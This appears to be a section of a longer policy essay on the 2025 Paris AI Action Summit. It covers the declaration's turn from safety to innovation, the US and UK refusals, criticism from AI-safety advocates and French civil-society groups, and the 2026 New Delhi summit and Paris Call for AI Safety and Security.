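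By the end of 2026 Macron was asking the rest of Europe for help. On 2 December the Élysée published its *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026) and announced EFAI, a public-private programme for European AI research, in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Macron also urged Europe to invest faster to keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). The sums involved are far more than France can afford. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques estimated in 2025 that Europe had 4% of the world's AI computing power and would need €500 billion to €700 billion to reach 16%, its share of the world economy, by 2030.

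## The Paris summit's turn from safety to innovation and the objections to it

None of Saliou's articles on the Paris summit or its successors was available, though in October 2026 she published an interview in *Next* about workers the summit overlooked. The official texts and speeches show fairly clearly how the focus shifted from safety to innovation.

The British government capped attendance at the Bletchley Park summit at 100 people from 30 countries, while France brought more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries to the Grand Palais in Paris. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the larger attendance made consensus much harder but helped France attract investment. The name also changed, from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit.

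### What the declaration left out

The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) lists 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories, though CSIS counted 61. China and India signed. The signatories wanted wider access to AI, less concentrated markets and more international cooperation. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Chile, also founded a platform for public-interest AI.

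On the harms that worry the two camps of critics, the text contains the following:

| Subject | Content of the declaration |
|---|---|
| Loss of human control | Nothing |
| Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Nothing |
| False information | A promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" |
| Surveillance | Nothing |
| Discrimination | Nothing by name, but equality between women and men is on a list of topics for global reflection |
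| Work | A network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, training and working conditions |
| Environment | An observatory on AI and energy at the International Energy Agency |

The signatories list safety as a topic alongside equality, without any detail. Elsewhere they use "safe" and "secure" beside "ethical" and "trustworthy", but the only danger they specify is false information. Many of the same governments had written about catastrophic harm fifteen months earlier.

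They also let the AI companies off lightly. Several companies had promised in Seoul to publish risk thresholds by the Paris summit and had not done so, but the English text merely "note[s] the voluntary commitments" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories also did not mention the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned after Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts had published it less than two weeks before the summit, largely so that the leaders in Paris could use it.

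### Vance, Britain and Macron

Six of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley Park are missing from the list of Paris signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Turkey. The first two got nearly all the attention. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) is a rather misleading headline, because the declaration contained little about safety.

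JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He complained of Europe's "excessive regulation" and criticised two EU laws, the GDPR on personal data and the Digital Services Act on online platforms, according to eWeek. He wanted international rules that "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it". He also warned against working with authoritarian governments, evidently meaning China.

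Vance's speech is the main evidence for why the United States refused to sign the declaration, and the philosopher John Tasioulas used it that way in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*. But the speech does little to show what was wrong with the declaration, which was not binding and did not mention either of the laws Vance attacked.

Britain's reasons were more specific. Its government thought the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Tasioulas suspected that it mainly wanted to stay close to Washington and regulate less cautiously than the EU. That is probably partly true, but Britain signed a cybersecurity agreement in Paris and joined the summit's Coalition for Sustainable AI, so it wasn't refusing everything Vance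 might dislike. Three days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its stated concern about national security fairly well.

After the refusals, France tried to play down the importance of the declaration, according to heise online's *AI summit in Paris*.

Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, told investors the evening before Vance's speech that Europe must simplify its rules and was usually "too slow". Vance's speech made it easy to overlook this and see France as the defender of regulation. Macron promised to treat data centres like the rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral, with a fixed timetable, lighter procedures and one person in charge. The government had 35 sites ready, and France had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before. He joked that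 France's version of the American "drill, baby, drill" was "plug, baby, plug". He left "smart regulation" for the next day's talks among leaders and did not mention severe risks.

Vance and Macron disagreed about who should lead in AI and whether to work with China, but they largely agreed on the need to go faster. Shortly after the summit, the European Commission withdrew a proposed law that would have made it easier to sue companies for harm done by AI, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*. Vance and industry leaders had criticised the proposal.

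### The objection from AI safety

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. He wanted governments to focus more on the misuse of AI for weapons, systems that might act against their makers' wishes, and AI's effects on jobs. He thought extremely capable systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

Amodei sells such systems, so a sceptic could discount his warning as advertising. The safety report that Bengio chaired is harder to discount in this way. It acknowledged that experts disagree about whether humans could lose control of AI, and it treated hacking and help with biological weapons as more immediate problems with better evidence behind them.

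The best argument on this side is that leaders seldom meet in such numbers, so they should spend international summits on problems that no country can solve alone. France can correct its welfare agency's algorithm on its own, but it needs other countries to help protect it against a model that a company trains in California or Hangzhou and that helps attackers everywhere.

Many people in French technology policy thought the danger was remote. Around the time of the summit, Jean-François Lucas, who runs the think tank Renaissance Numérique, took part in a debate on whether AI is an existential threat. His short answer was "Yes and no, but mostly no", according to Renaissance Numérique's *News 14 February 2025* (2025). That was a reasonable view, but it is a weak reason to leave the subject out of a declaration, because unlikely dangers can still be worth guarding against.

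A more serious problem for the campaigners is that the summit probably could not have given them what they wanted. The United States refused a non-binding text that barely touched on safety, and it was very unlikely to sign one that set limits for American companies. Still, even without American consent, the other governments could have named the risks that worried them and asked the companies for their missing thresholds.

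### The objection from French civil society

The Hiatus coalition brought together more than twenty organisations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and the LDH, a human rights league. Four days before the summit, they argued in a Le Monde opinion piece, *L’intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique, renforce les injustices* (2025), that AI was speeding up ecological disaster, deepening injustice and concentrating power, and that people should resist its mass deployment. Their manifesto, La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World* (2025), denounced the "subjugation of public policy to the interests of the tech industry". They also pointed out that such promises have accompanied computers for over half a century.

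Amnesty International France (2025) predicted that the summit would largely ignore threats to human rights, and set out four major risks, starting with mass surveillance. ARTICLE 19's *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* suggests that the prediction was about right. The group, which defends freedom of expression, found that discussion of risks was "largely absent" and singled out von der Leyen for presenting an almost entirely positive picture of AI.

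On the afternoon of 10 February, a counter-summit met at the Théâtre de la Concorde, near the Grand Palais. The philosopher Éric Sadin devised it and the journalists' union SNJ helped to organise it, according to the Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices' *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l’IA* (2025), a statement of support from artists' and authors' unions. Nouvel Hay's *Un contre-sommet de l’I.A* (2025) reported that about twenty speakers, including teachers, translators, dubbing artists and animators, were due to describe how AI was already affecting their daily work.

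The official summit also showed art, but mostly as a backdrop, according to Le Quotidien de l'Art (2025). Some 1,500 guests talked beneath huge screens of work made with AI. Macron came closest to answering the counter-summit that evening, when he promised to keep defending copyright and said that AI tools would assist human creators.

The harms these critics described were already documented, which strengthened their case. The French state was in an awkward position as host because its own welfare agency was using the fraud-detection algorithm that Saliou had reported on. The state could change that without a scientific panel or China's signature.

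*Ne pas voir le travail de données nécessaire à l’IA nous arrange* (2026), Saliou's interview with the sociologist Clément Le Ludec, puts her closer to this group than to the safety campaigners. They discussed his book on people who label data for the French AI market, many of them in Madagascar. Le Ludec began in 2018 by studying people in France who did small data tasks online. Many in his sample lived on the RSA, France's minimum income benefit, so €50 a month from this work was more than pocket money to them. He then looked at French-speaking Africa because researchers knew that English-language work had gone to India but knew much less about where French-language work went.

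Saliou's introduction summarised Le Ludec's argument that stories about automation make people forget this labour. The mocking subtitle, "Achetez ma machine automatique ! Elle est belle, elle est magique !" ("Buy my automatic machine! It's beautiful, it's magic!"), suggests that she or her editors agree. The summit's observatories would not obviously help these workers, since they were set up to study what AI does to the labour market, and the declaration does not mention the people whose labour goes into making AI.

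The activists may blame AI for too much. Before the summit, the engineer Bortzmeyer made this criticism of one activist appeal, although he generally agreed with the organisations behind it and was just as tired of the hype. For example, halting AI would not have brought back Eliott's medical history.

### Where the critics agree

Both groups of critics were right about the declaration, which leaves out both surveillance and loss of control. Both also lost out when the European Commission withdrew its liability proposal. A right to sue could help someone whom a recruitment program unfairly rejects, and would give developers of dangerous models a reason to be careful.

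Despite their similar names, Hiatus and Pause IA, a French group that campaigns on AI safety, would pause different things. Hiatus opposes mass deployment of AI in general, including data centres and ordinary office software. Someone who worries mainly about catastrophe may be happy with AI in hospitals and tax offices, and want to stop only the few most capable models.

The summit also bears on the 2023 claim by Saliou, Kayser-Bril and Bellio that industry was boosting talk of extinction. Many technology companies came to Paris, yet the declaration does not mention extinction, and ARTICLE 19 thought the lack of discussion of risks suited the companies very well. Saliou could reply that companies change their message to fit the occasion, stressing danger when they want to look responsible and growth when they want land and electricity. That is plausible, but it would mean that the distraction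 in Paris was optimism rather than talk of extinction, as in the AI Commission's report.

### The organisers' defence

Macron had made Anne Bouverot, former co-chair of the AI Commission, his special envoy for the summit. On 5 February she appeared before the foreign affairs committee of the lower house of parliament. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères* lists two other speakers, Google France's head of public policy and an adviser from the foreign ministry. It lists nobody from a union or a campaign group.

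The official case for the summit was that AI affects everyone, so the summit should include more countries and cover more subjects. The signatories wrote of an urgent need to reduce inequality and help developing countries build their own AI capacity. Senegal and Cambodia, for example, signed in Paris but had not signed at Bletchley Park. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) shows that the organisers invited artists and non-governmental organisations as well as companies.

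*IA : la voie citoyenne*, from the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, describes a public event that the state's advisory council on digital technology held for the summit. The event's sessions covered people's dealings with the administration, access to rights and AI at work. All three are Saliou's subjects, but the declaration included a practical measure only on work.

The public-interest platform is probably the best part of the defence. It was meant to support open data, audits and shared computing power, which most of the summit's critics would welcome. A foundation, Current AI, began this work with about $400 million, which is a lot for a public-interest project but less than 0.4% of the private investment Macron celebrated that week.

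Widening the agenda was a fair response to people who thought the Bletchley Park summit too narrow, but it didn't require giving safety less attention. The signatories could have kept a page on severe risks and still invited countries such as Senegal.

### New Delhi and the Paris Call

India hosted the next summit, in February 2026. HEC Paris' *India Summit Asks If AI Can Scale Without Breaking Trust* (2026) reports that researchers at a conference in Paris shortly before it argued that the next step was "better proof" that AI systems are reliable, rather than more AI. In New Delhi the United States rejoined the signatories, and both it and China backed a call for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. The text required very little of those who signed it. Critics thought it too generic to protect the public, according to AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

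France returned to the subject of safety in the autumn. In October its foreign minister looked back on an unprecedented series of events at the UN Security Council, according to Puel's *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Élysée's appeal to European industrial leaders in December is separate from the Paris Call.

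| Text | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | 58 countries and two regional bodies | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Dozens of countries | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | No | No |

The Paris Call is much closer to what safety campaigners had wanted in 2025. Its signatories promised to have AI systems tested externally and to share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could be useful, because a fault in one company's model may well turn up in another's. But the signatories promised testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, so even a strict version would not have covered two of the largest developers.

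Neither group of critics was satisfied. The Paris-region branch of the environmental movement Les Soulèvements de la Terre planned an evening against AI on 5 November, with debates on click workers, land and state surveillance, according to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Penser Demain #3. Résister à l’IA-bsurde*. The evening was part of a European mobilisation against data centres. Pause IA called a march for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand an international treaty to stop the AI race, according to Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*.
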